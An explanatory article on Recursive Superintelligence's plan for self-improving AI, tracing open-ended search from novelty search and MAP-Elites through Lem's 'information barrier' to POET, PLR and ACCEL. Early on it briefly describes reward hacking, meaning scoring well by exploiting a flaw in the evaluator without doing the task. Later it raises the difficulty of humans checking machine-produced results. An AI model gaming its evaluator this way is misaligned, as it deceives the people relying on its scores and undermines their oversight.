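# Recursive Superintelligence's plan for self-improving AI through open-ended algorithms

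## Self-improving AI, the research loop and open-ended search

Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive) is a company building an AI system that does AI research by itself, starting with how to make AI better. It came out of stealth in May 2026 with $650 million in backing (The Decoder, *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*). Its co-founder and chief scientist, Tim Rocktäschel, is a professor of AI at University College London and, according to his London Tech Week biography, formerly led the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind.

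According to its launch page, the company is betting that the fastest path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. The idea of self-improving AI goes back to an argument made in 1965, and the idea of open-ended algorithms goes back to earlier work on artificial evolution that Rocktäschel's co-founder Jeff Clune helped develop.

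### The research loop

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a research loop: propose an idea, implement it, run an experiment, validate the result, and use the outcome to choose the next experiment. In one of the post's tasks, a program has five minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU) to train a small language model, which then has to predict text it has not seen. The score is in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of that text, so lower is better.

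Suppose the current program scores 1.000 (the numbers here are invented). The idea is that the learning rate, the size of the adjustments training makes to the model, drops too early. Implementing a later drop means changing a few lines of code. The experiment is one five-minute run, which scores 0.994.

Validation has to rule out two other explanations for the gain. One is luck, because training starts from random numbers and two runs of the same program differ. Ten fresh runs of each version might average 0.996 for the new program and 1.000 for the old, with single runs varying by about 0.001. The gain would then be real but smaller than it first looked. The other explanation is that the new code improves the score without improving the model, for instance by letting the model train on the text used for scoring. If both explanations are ruled out, the next experiment might keep the learning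 rate high for even longer.

The evaluator is the test, program or judge that does the scoring, and the loop depends heavily on it. Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctorate on self-improving AI, says that verification is the real gap on the way to autonomous systems, because the process may stop after one round if an AI cannot tell whether its own result is good. A five-minute score with little noise is about as favourable as conditions get, and Recursive picked its first benchmarks partly for that reason.

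### When improvement becomes recursive

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case that such a loop could reinforce itself. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

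That argument centres on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved system carries out the next round of improvement. Good assumed a machine already far more capable than human designers. Today's companies have systems that do only some parts of a researcher's job, so they cannot simply assume his conclusion.

If a coding agent (a language model with tools that let it write, run and change programs) carries out the five-minute experiment, the small model gets better but the agent does not change. Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, used much the same example in his TechCrunch interview, *AI that improves itself indefinitely*. He said it is "just improvement" when an AI makes some other thing better, whether a machine-learning system or a letter.

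If the agent rewrites its own tools and then completes 60 of 100 test tasks instead of 50, it has improved itself once. The process becomes recursive when the 60-task version does the next rewrite, and it starts to compound only if that version does the rewrite better than the 50-task version would have. A fair test would give both versions the same budget for the second rewrite and compare the results. If the results are equal, the first improvement did not contribute to the second.

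Even real compounding need not lead to runaway growth. If the second rewrite adds 5 tasks, the third adds 2.5, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the agent will never solve more than 70 tasks.

Companies disagree about what counts as self-improving AI. Huamani and Ortutay reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that some include any feedback from AI on improving models, while others mean AI that does the whole job autonomously. By the looser definition, AI has been improving itself for years, since developers already use one generation of models to write code for the next. Recursive uses the stricter definition, which requires ideas, implementation and validation all to be automatic.

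### Why a goal can mislead a search

The simplest way to automate the research loop is to keep every change that improves the score. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a program that does this. As First Break AI's *Autoresearch* describes it, an agent edits the training script, trains for five minutes, keeps the edit if the score improved and undoes it if not. The program optimises towards a fixed goal, because it keeps one current best script and accepts only edits that improve a single score. This works as long as each step on the way to a better script is itself an improvement. Otherwise, the search ends in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere.

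An open-ended algorithm has no final goal. It is meant to keep producing new and useful things, each a possible starting point for others. Recursive takes biological and cultural evolution as its models, since both accumulate varied discoveries and build on them. The algorithmic counterpart is an archive, which stores varied earlier discoveries from which the search takes its next starting points. In *Open-Endedness and World Models*, Rocktäschel (2025) argued that superintelligence requires a shift from narrow optimisation to open-ended search, and credited Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Clune with pioneering it in AI. He and his colleagues had proposed a formal definition of this kind of search in 2024.

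The maze experiment in Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) best shows why anyone would give up the goal. A simulated robot had to get from a starting point to an end point in a fixed time. A small neural network steered it, using six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm bred the networks by picking high scorers as parents and making randomly altered copies of them.

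Between the two main versions of the experiment, Lehman and Stanley changed only the score. In one, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. In the other, novelty search, the score was

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the spot where the robot finished, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k finishing spots nearest to it among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that were novel in their time. dist is the squared distance between two spots. A robot scored well if it finished where few others had, whether or not that was nearer the goal. The program used the goal only as a condition for stopping.

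On the harder of two mazes, novelty search produced a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs. Goal-directed search succeeded in 3 runs (a later passage in the paper gives 4), no better than a control that chose parents at random, which succeeded in 4.

This happens because the maze has dead ends that run close to the goal. A robot that drives into one scores well because it finishes near the goal, even though a wall blocks its way. To do better, a robot has to turn away and take a path that leads farther from the goal for some distance. Robots that get halfway along that path score worse than those in the dead end, so the search drops them before any descendant can reach the goal.

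Those halfway robots are stepping stones, discoveries that score poorly themselves but make a later, better one reachable. Novelty search kept them because, once many robots had finished in the dead end, another that finished there scored almost nothing for novelty.

Lehman and Stanley also tested the limits of this result. On the easier maze both methods succeeded in every run, though novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average against about 56,000. When they removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so that robots could wander into empty space, novelty search solved it in only 5 runs of 100 and goal-directed search in 2. The empty space allowed endless new behaviours, but hardly any of them taught a robot about mazes. When they measured novelty by distance from the goal instead of by finishing spot, success fell to 11 runs in 40. Novelty search works when someone has chosen a description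 of behaviour in which new behaviours tend to be useful, and that choice is unusually easy in a maze.

### MAP-Elites

Novelty search does not take into account how good a solution is. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents MAP-Elites, an algorithm that selects for both variety and quality. It is a form of quality-diversity search, which keeps the best solution found of each kind instead of only the best overall.

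1. The user chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells: short and light, short and heavy, and so on.
2. The algorithm generates some random solutions, measures the performance and features of each, and puts each in the cell that its features fit. If two fit the same cell, the better one stays.
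3. It picks a filled cell at random and makes an altered copy of the solution there, sometimes mixing in parts of a second solution.
4. It measures the copy. The copy's own features decide its cell, which need not be its parent's.
5. If that cell is empty, the copy goes in. If not, the better of the two stays and the other goes.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the time or computing budget runs out.

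The filled grid is the archive. A solution competes only with the one already in its cell, so a slow, heavy robot stays in the archive as long as it is the fastest heavy robot found so far.

A grid of four cells is enough to show how this helps. In the five-minute training task, the two features can be model size and batch size, each either small or large. Batch size is the amount of text the program processes before each adjustment to the model. The numbers are again invented.

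| Round | Parent | Change | Child's cell | Bits per byte | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | small model, large batch | 1.000 | stored |
| 1 | small model, large batch | bigger model | large model, large batch | 1.040 | cell empty, stored |
| 2 | small model, large batch | new learning rate | small model, large batch | 0.995 | replaces 1.000 |
| 3 | large model, large batch | smaller batch | large model, small batch | 0.960 | cell empty, stored |

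The program from round 1 is the worst in the table because its large model runs slowly and gets too few adjustments in five minutes to learn much. Its child in round 3 uses smaller batches, which allow more adjustments in the same time, and becomes the best program in the archive.

Karpathy's keep-or-undo loop would have discarded the large model in round 1 and accepted the new learning rate. It might then have tried smaller batches on the small model. That model already gets plenty of adjustments, and more would only add noise, so the score might be, say, 1.005. The loop would undo this change too and stay at 0.995. The large model and smaller batches each hurt the score when tried alone and improve it only when combined.

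With four cells, one could try every combination. The case for the archive rests on searches too large for that, and Mouret and Clune had some evidence from one. They evolved small neural networks to judge whether an eight-pixel image showed an object on both its left and its right side, and sorted them on a grid of 512 by 512 cells. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm even at finding the single best network, which was all the conventional algorithm was designed to do. They also traced the ancestry of four stored networks, picked at random, and found that the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid, as one would expect if stepping stones mattered. However, they called the paper an early draft and planned to redo its experiments.

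MAP-Elites gives open-ended search a way to store discoveries that keeps weak but unusual ones. It is not open-ended by itself, because a person chooses the features and the grid has a fixed number of cells, so there is nothing left to find once each cell holds its best possible solution.

Storing them also has a drawback: as the archive grows, each program is less likely to be picked as a parent. In round 3 the archive held two programs, so the weak one had a one in two chance of being picked. With a thousand filled cells, the chance would be one in a thousand. Simulated mazes take so little compute that a search can waste many trials. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials on average to solve the hard maze. The same number of training experiments, at five minutes each on one GPU, would take four months, so a search over training programs needs better proposals than random changes.

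## Stanisław Lem's information barrier, 1964

Good expected machines to take over invention because they would be better at it than people. A year before Good's paper, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem had proposed automating science in *Summa Technologiae* (1964) because he thought civilisation would run out of scientists. Rocktäschel draws on that argument for Recursive.

### Running out of scientists

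Lem treated science as a communication channel between a civilisation and the world it studies. Each scientist can take in only a limited amount of information, so a civilisation widens the channel by adding scientists. Their findings raise more questions, which need still more scientists. Drawing on work such as the historian Derek de Solla Price's, Lem wrote that the number of scientists doubled every ten years and the number of discoveries only every thirty. At those rates, the number of scientists grows eightfold in thirty years while discoveries double, so discoveries per scientist fall to a quarter, halving every 15 years.

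The table applies his two rates to an invented country with a constant population, where one person in a thousand is a scientist at the start.

| Year | Scientists per 1,000 people | Discoveries a year | Discoveries per scientist (year 0 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 8 | 200 | 25 |
| 60 | 64 | 400 | 6.3 |
| 90 | 512 | 800 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 1,008 | 1.0 |

By year 100 the country would need more scientists than it has people. Even with ten times the population and the same number of scientists at the start, it would reach this point only 33 years later.

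Lem expected every inhabitant of the Earth to be a scientist in about fifty years if growth continued. That was too soon even by his own figures. Doubling every ten years gives a 32-fold increase in fifty years, so one person in 32 would already have had to be a scientist in 1964. But his argument does not depend on the date, because the number of scientists cannot grow faster than the population forever.

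Lem called this point the information barrier, or "megabyte bomb". Science would continue beyond it, but people would have to choose which research to neglect, and he warned that they might choose wrongly. He argued that technology nearly always comes from research that had no practical goal, and that nobody can tell beforehand which research will lead to it. This is close to Lehman and Stanley's reason for keeping robots that seemed to be heading the wrong way.

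Lem's illustration was a lottery with a million tickets, a thousand of them winning, in which someone who buys half the tickets might win nothing. That practically cannot happen with a thousand prizes, and the buyer would win about 500. The comparison works better if one prize is worth more than all the others together, since buying half the tickets then gives only an even chance of winning it.

### Win, draw or defeat

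Lem described what could follow as a game between civilisation and nature. He gave three possible outcomes and noted that there could be others.

A civilisation defeated by the information barrier stops studying everything and concentrates on a few subjects, then runs short of people for those too. Neglecting one field harms the fields that depend on it, as chemistry and medicine depend on physics. The society may have to restrict births or the choice of profession, and the effects of a wrong decision about research may not appear for centuries.

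In a draw, the civilisation builds "a world within a world", an artificial reality that shields it from the excess of information in nature and produces information of its own.

To win, it needs channels of unlimited capacity. Lem did not think an "army of artificial scientists" would be enough, because it would leave the structure of science unchanged and could not grow for ever. It would only delay the crisis. At Lem's rate of one doubling every ten years, using machines to multiply the research workforce by 1,000, or about ten doublings, would delay the crisis by about a century. Multiplying it by a million would delay the crisis by about two centuries. This calculation assumes that an artificial scientist is no better than a human one and never improves.

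Lem thought a real victory might come from an intelligence amplifier, a machine that would soon surpass human scientists. He credited the idea to W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things). The builder has to make something cleverer than himself, but any plan he writes in advance limits how clever it can be. Lem proposed working without a plan, by assembling the machine from parts nobody fully understands and judging it by what it does. As a crude example, he described single-celled animals that had swallowed iron powder, so that a magnetic field could steer them. He admitted that such trials had not led to any breakthrough.

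Tom Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, credits Lem with anticipating deep learning because he expected people to evolve machine intelligence rather than design it. The comparison is partly fair, since developers of neural networks choose the training method and the test but do not write out the workings of the finished model. However, Lem looked for his amplifier in chemistry and living cells, and he offered no training method.

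### Information farming

Lem wrote most about the other route to victory, information farming, which meant growing theories and selecting the ones that predict best. He modelled it on a fertilised egg, which develops into an organism through an immense number of chemical reactions that no one has to write down.

Ashby had pointed out that random noise will eventually produce any formula, so all the work is in selecting the right ones. Lem wanted to start with far less variety and with what scientists already knew, because a process that started from nothing might take as long as biological evolution had.

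Lem described the farm in general terms, but a pendulum can serve as an example. Scientists first choose which features of the pendulum to record, such as its length, weight and colour. They encode its starting state in trillions of large molecules, each built to change over time in a way that might match the pendulum's motion. A device that Lem called a sieve observes the real pendulum and produces other molecules that record its state. If a growing molecule has reached the same state, it fits together with one of these and moves on to another sieve, which tests it against a later state. Molecules that do not match drop out. After enough sieves, the remaining molecules are a working model of that one pendulum.

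Other molecules go through the same process for other pendulums. The farm then grows a second generation, which has to predict the behaviour of the first-generation molecules while leaving out some of the features. A molecule that leaves out colour still predicts correctly, but one that leaves out length fails. Selection continues until the survivors are practically identical, at which point they amount to a theory of pendulums. Theories of different classes of things can then compete to become parts of a more general theory.

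Lem summed up the rule of selection as "that which expresses the environment most adequately survives". Theories are tested against the phenomenon itself, which leaves less room for reward hacking than a test written by people does, although a faulty sensor in the sieve would still cause wrong theories to be selected.

Lem called his farm an inverted tree because it starts from many separate phenomena (700 million in his example) and ends with one theory that covers them all. Biological evolution, in comparison, started from a single kind of cell and branched into millions of species. In this respect the farm is also the reverse of an open-ended algorithm such as MAP-Elites, which fills its archive with solutions that differ from one another.

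Lem did not claim to know how to build any of this, or even what material to use. He compared himself to a master who teaches dragon-fighting to a pupil who can never find a dragon.

### Results that nobody understands

Lem used "black box" to mean a device that gives useful results by unknown means. People are black boxes to themselves, since someone can jump over a ditch without being able to write down the equations for the jump. No single person understands every device in a modern society, but somebody understands each one. Lem expected this to change with sufficiently complex machines, which nobody would understand.

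Lem was willing to accept this. A gardener picks apples without asking how the tree made them. Scientists regard that attitude as a sin, but he thought they would come to adopt it. He believed the theories from his farm would be less opaque than a black box, because people could translate them into a language they understood. Often they would not need a translation, because to find out where five planets will be next year, for example, they could let the molecules develop and read off the answer.

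Lem saw a danger in black boxes that make decisions. He imagined one running a steel mill so well that it bankrupted all its competitors and brought down the country's economy.

### What Rocktäschel takes from Lem

According to The Decoder, Rocktäschel draws on Lem's idea of a barrier, the point where knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with or integrate. The outlet also reports that Recursive wants to break through this barrier by automating the scientific method, beginning with AI research. Both statements are The Decoder's paraphrases, not quotations from Rocktäschel.

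His own earlier case for automation rested on AI's capabilities rather than on Lem's argument about human limits. In *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, the abstract of his 2025 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR, he argued that combining open-endedness with foundation models (large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks) points towards automating innovation itself.

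The Decoder's version of the barrier also differs slightly from Lem's. Lem worried mainly about the number of scientists, while The Decoder describes a limit on how much people can absorb. Adding artificial researchers would help with a shortage of scientists, at least for a time. But if people cannot absorb what science already knows, a machine that can connect findings across fields would help more, and extra researchers might make things worse by publishing more papers.

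Recursive's plan follows Lem in automating research and modeling it on evolution, but the company and Lem differ on how far this can go. In Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS*, Recursive predicts that its advantage "will compound" as its research loops run autonomously. Lem would have agreed only if the researchers themselves got better. To keep discoveries doubling every thirty years with a fixed number of machines, each machine would have to double the amount of research it does every ten years. Recursive is therefore relying on something closer to Lem's amplifier than to his army, and its plan depends on the system improving its ability to do research faster than research gets harder.

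### Is research getting harder?

The best-known evidence that it is comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They started from a simple identity:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

If the number of researchers rises and the growth rate does not, research productivity must have fallen. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years. That is close to the 15 years implied by Lem's figures, although he counted discoveries rather than percentage growth, which the paper used.

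Another economist, Benjamin Jones, had proposed a reason in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. In American patent records, he found that inventors were making their first inventions at older ages, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. This supports the barrier as The Decoder describes it, in which people struggle to absorb existing knowledge.

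One good reason not to treat the matter as settled is that the result of Bloom and his colleagues depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling a chip's transistor count adds 2,000 transistors if it started with 2,000, and a billion if it started with a billion. Researchers have become enormously more productive if progress is measured by the number of transistors added. Percentages are a natural measure for studying economic growth, but they do not show that ideas themselves are running out.

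In *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), Yoshiki Ando, James Bessen and Xiupeng Wang found that the returns to research spending rose sharply among US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. They suggest that companies now find useful ideas more easily but that each new idea also makes rivals' technology obsolete sooner, which would explain why productivity growth in the whole economy has not sped up. If so, automated research could be very profitable for the companies that own it while benefiting everyone else less.

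Raw material for ideas is also plentiful. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay that uses the economist Martin Weitzman's example of the light bulb, treats every invention as a combination of existing parts. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs. If one pair in a hundred proves useful (an invented rate), the next round has about 150 ideas, which can form 11,175 pairs. This growth starts slowly and then explodes. Long before it does, there are too many combinations to test, so testing becomes the scarce resource. That is the most favourable case for Recursive's research loop, provided that experiments are cheap and the evaluator is reliable.

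### From too few researchers to too many results

Automation can lift Lem's limit on the number of researchers as far as computing power and laboratories allow, but it does not increase what people can understand. The University of Oxford's *Generative closed-loop AI* suggests that machines might explore hypotheses inaccessible to human reasoning and find correlations that work but that people struggle to understand. People might then turn to research governance, deciding when to trust or challenge the machine.

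The lack of an explanation matters more for some results than for others. If a new training program produces a better model in the same five minutes, and the gain recurs in new runs, developers can use the program without knowing why it works. A doctor who prescribes a drug based on an unexplained correlation is in a worse position, because she cannot tell in which patients the correlation will not hold.

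The volume of results is also a problem. A group that can check 100 results a year will leave half of them unchecked if the system produces 200, and 99% if it produces 10,000. The group can have another machine do the checking, but then it has to rely on that machine's evaluations, and people can check only a sample of them.

Lem meant his farm to deal with the information barrier by replacing millions of separate findings with a few general theories. An open-ended algorithm keeps adding to its archive, so people will have more to absorb than before unless something also condenses its findings.

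## Training agents on generated tasks, 2019–2024

The mazes in Lehman and Stanley's experiment never changed, so a robot that had reached the goal had nothing harder to learn. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has the same limit. Once an agent earns nearly the full reward on every training task, it gets almost no signal about how to improve, and it may still fail on tasks that differ only slightly from those it practised. People can add harder tasks by hand, but then the agent's progress is limited by the tasks they can think of.

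Alternatively, a program can generate the tasks as well. Most randomly generated tasks are either ones the agent can already do or ones no agent could do, so the hard part is picking the few that will teach it something. Clune worked on an early solution at Uber, and Rocktäschel worked on later ones at University College London (UCL), Facebook and Google DeepMind.

### POET

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) generated obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. A small neural network moves the walker's hips and knees based on ten rangefinder readings of the terrain and 14 measurements of the walker's body and movement. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting and motor effort, and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the attempt. To solve a course, it has to reach the far end with at least 230 points.

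Each course has a few numeric settings: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps, and ground roughness. POET pairs each course with its own network. It starts with flat ground and an untrained network, then cycles through three operations.

1. **Generating courses.** If a network scores at least 200 on its course, POET can copy the course and randomly change some of its numbers. The new course starts with a copy of the parent's network, and POET keeps it only if that network scores between 50 and 300 there. Among the courses that pass, it favours those that differ most from current and earlier ones.
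2. **Training.** POET tries 512 random variations of each network on its own course and shifts the network towards the variations that scored well.
3. **Transfer.** At intervals, POET tests every network on every other course, both as it is and after one training step there. If one of them beats the course's own network, a copy of it takes over.

Suppose a network has learned to cross small gaps (the scores here are invented). It scores 320 on a new course with even smaller gaps, 140 on one with wider gaps, and −60 on one with gaps so wide that it falls into the first. POET keeps only the 140-point course, because the first is too easy and the third is too hard. In the main experiment, POET held 20 courses at a time and dropped the oldest to make room. Unlike MAP-Elites, which fills a grid that a person has laid out in advance, POET keeps adding new problems.

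In one POET run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET then made a copy of the course with small stumps added. The crouching walker kept stumbling there, but after several hundred rounds of training it learned to stand up and jump. At round 1,175, POET transferred the standing walker back to the flat course, where it beat the crouching walker. After equal further training, the walker that had learned on stumps scored 349 and the crouching walker 309.

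### POET against direct training

Wang and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on each of five courses that POET had generated and solved, using the same training method. The best of five runs scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on large steps and 19.2 on a mixture of obstacles. POET's own networks had scored above 230 on all five. The new networks had learned to move forward and then freeze in front of a dangerous obstacle, because falling was penalized and a failed jump scored worse than standing still.

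A second, fairer control used a planned curriculum. The walker started on flat ground and trained on progressively harder courses leading to a target course taken from POET, advancing each time it scored 200. This often worked when the target was extreme in only one respect (stump height, gap width or roughness), but it fell well short when the target was extreme in two or three.

The comparison favours POET in two ways. All the targets were courses that POET had already solved, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen beforehand. They also gave each control run only as many training steps as POET had spent on the line of courses leading to the target. POET had also trained on many other courses, because there was no way to tell in advance which would be useful.

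The transfer experiment does not have these problems. In three full runs, 49% to 54% of roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a course's network succeeded. When Wang and colleagues turned off only transfer, POET solved no course that was extreme in all three respects.

Each of POET's main runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or some 61,000 core-hours, to train walkers in a two-dimensional world. The values describing each course also had maximums, so POET would eventually run out of harder courses. In a follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), the team wrote that the original still struggled to balance creativity and optimisation.

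POET's score range of 50 to 300 was another weakness because it suits only this walker and this scoring system. Using POET for another task would require finding new limits.

### Prioritized Level Replay

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020), from UCL and Facebook, proposed a rule, PLR, that needs no such limits. The paper uses games in which a generator can produce any number of levels, each a different layout of the same game. PLR leaves level design to the generator and decides, before each attempt, whether to give the agent a new level or an old one, and which old one.

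The rule relies on a part that many agents already have, a value function V, which forecasts how much reward the agent will still collect from its current situation. The error in that forecast at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at that step, sₜ is the situation, and γ is a discount, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. PLR scores a level by the average size of the errors in the agent's latest attempt:

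score = (1/T) · Σₜ | Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ |

T is the number of steps in the attempt. The inner sum runs from step t to the end, so a surprise late in the attempt also counts against earlier forecasts. λ (between 0 and 1) sets how quickly that effect fades.

The agent correctly predicts failure on levels it always fails and success on levels it has mastered. Its prediction errors are large on levels it solves only some of the time, and Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel expected it to learn most from those levels.

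PLR then ranks the levels by score and picks one at random, with chances given by

chance = (1 − ρ) · P(score) + ρ · P(staleness)

P(score) is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), so a small β strongly favours the top-ranked level. P(staleness) is proportional to the number of attempts since the agent last played the level. It is included because a level's score becomes outdated as the agent changes.

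Suppose an agent attempts three mazes, getting 1 point for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that γ and λ equal 1 and that the agent's forecast stays the same throughout an attempt. The score is then the gap between the result and the forecast. With β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the settings the researchers used for their main benchmark, the chances are as follows.

| Maze | Forecast | Latest result | Score | Rank | Attempts since last played | Chance of being next |
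|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nearly mastered | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 2 | 10 | 2.6% |
| B: solved half the time | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 90.4% |
| C: goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 28 | 7.0% |

The weights by rank are 1 for first place, 1/2¹⁰ for second and 1/3¹⁰ for third, so maze B, in first place, gets 99.9% of P(score). Its share of P(staleness) is 2 out of 40, or 5%. Its total chance is 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 5% = 90.4%. As the agent gets better at B, its forecast rises towards 1, the errors shrink, and a harder maze can take first place.

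The main test used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels they had never seen. On average, agents trained with PLR scored 28% more than agents that picked training levels at random. Combining PLR with an existing method that alters the images an agent sees raised the gain to 76%. PLR produced statistically significant gains in 10 of the 16 games. In BigFish the average score rose from 3.7 to 10.9, while in Maze it stayed at 5.5.

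In a second test, the researchers used grid mazes of known difficulty but did not give PLR the difficulty levels. PLR moved the agent from easier to harder mazes anyway, although on the hardest set it found no useful order for about the first 4,000 agent updates. With only 6,000 training mazes, it still produced better agents than random selection from about 4 billion mazes.

### Regret

PLR worked, but its score had no theory behind it. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, supplied one by connecting it to regret, which measures how much better an agent could have done:

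regret = best achievable average score on the level − the agent's average score on it

In the example, regret is 0.05 for maze A, 0.50 for maze B and 0 for maze C, the same as the PLR scores. An impossible level has no regret because no agent could have done better. Searching for high-regret levels therefore avoids the walled-off mazes that a search for levels on which the agent does badly would produce.

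PLR's score and regret differ on other levels. If a maze is solvable but the agent has never solved it, regret is 1, while the PLR score is 0 because the agent correctly predicts failure. If a coin toss decides the result, regret is 0 because no strategy averages better than 0.5, but the PLR score stays at 0.5 because a prediction of 0.5 is always off by 0.5.

Training on high-regret levels can be modelled as a game in which a teacher picks levels to maximise the student's regret and the student tries to maximise its reward. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the student's worst-case regret is as low as any strategy can make it. If some strategy solves every solvable level perfectly, the student does too. However, training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

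The theory led to the surprising recommendation to train on less data. In the original PLR, the agent also learned from each new random level it tried. Jiang and colleagues proved that, at equilibrium, this could leave worst-case regret above the minimum by up to twice the range of possible scores multiplied by the share of training done on random levels. If scores range from 0 to 1 and random levels make up a tenth of training, that limit is 0.2. In their revised version, the agent plays new levels only so that PLR can score them, and it learns only from levels PLR has chosen to replay. This version outperformed the original on human-designed mazes and simulated Formula 1 tracks.

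Nobody knows the best achievable score on most levels, so regret has to be an estimate. Jiang and colleagues used two:

positive value loss = (1/T) · Σₜ max( Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0 )

maximum Monte Carlo = (1/T) · Σₜ ( R_max − V(sₜ) )

Positive value loss works like the PLR score but counts only attempts that go better than forecast, because only those are evidence that the agent could do better than it usually does. Maximum Monte Carlo compares the forecast with R_max, the highest total reward the agent has achieved on that level. If the agent's latest attempt at maze B had failed, positive value loss would be 0 and maximum Monte Carlo would still be 0.50.

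Neither estimate solves both of the problems above. A solvable maze scores zero until the agent first solves it by luck, and a coin toss keeps scoring above zero. The zero score for solvable mazes may do little harm in practice, since an agent that has no idea how to solve a maze often learns more from an easier one.

### ACCEL

PLR can only choose among levels that a random generator produces, and in a large space, few of these will suit a skilled agent. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore brought back POET's idea of altering earlier levels, in a method called ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels).

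ACCEL starts with the simplest levels, such as empty rooms, and stores those with the highest positive value loss, which it uses as an estimate of regret. It trains the agent on a stored level, then makes a few random edits to that level, such as adding or removing a block of wall. The agent tries the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL stores the new level if its estimated regret is high enough. The method assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only a little, so levels similar to a useful one are often useful too.

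After training in small mazes, ACCEL agents solved nearly all of the unfamiliar test mazes, while agents trained with PLR solved under 80%. (Both figures are averages over the middle half of the results.) In much larger mazes of 51 by 51 squares, ACCEL agents succeeded 53% of the time and PLR agents 25%. The successful agents had more or less learned to follow the left-hand wall, a long-known way to solve mazes.

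On the two-legged walker, where eight numbers describe each course, ACCEL reached nearly 75% of the best possible performance, almost three times PLR's score. It also generated courses that met POET's standard for extreme difficulty, although it had no explicit reward for novelty. On new random courses of that difficulty, ACCEL agents succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 1% for PLR agents.

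ACCEL needed far less computing power than POET because it trains one agent instead of a population, and it ran on a single GPU. Parker-Holder and colleagues say in one passage that ACCEL used less than 0.05% as much simulated experience as POET, and in another that it used less than 0.5%. Rerunning POET would have taken too much computing power, so they recreated six of its hardest courses from the published descriptions. ACCEL's agents rarely solved them, but nine of ten training runs produced an agent that solved at least one course at least once in 100 tries.

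POET aims to produce specialists, each good at its own course, while ACCEL aims to produce one generalist. A generalist is more useful on an unfamiliar course, but it may never master the hardest ones.

ACCEL also dropped POET's explicit preference for variety, so the levels it stored could all resemble one another as long as each still had high regret. Parker-Holder and colleagues thought that larger design spaces would probably need a way to encourage diversity, and Rainbow Teaming, a later system that generates attacks on language models, went back to a MAP-Elites archive for this. Diversity matters a good deal in open-ended search because high regret shows that a level is useful to the agent now but is little evidence of whether it could be a stepping stone later.

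### Genie

POET and ACCEL could rearrange stumps, gaps and walls, but someone had to program every kind of obstacle and the physics. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) instead tried to learn whole playable worlds from video. Rocktäschel helped conceive and lead the project at Google DeepMind, where Parker-Holder and Dennis also worked on it and Clune was an adviser.

A world model predicts what happens after a given action. Training one usually requires recordings of both the pictures and the actions, but internet videos of games do not show which buttons the player pressed. Genie uses three neural networks to learn from video without recorded actions.

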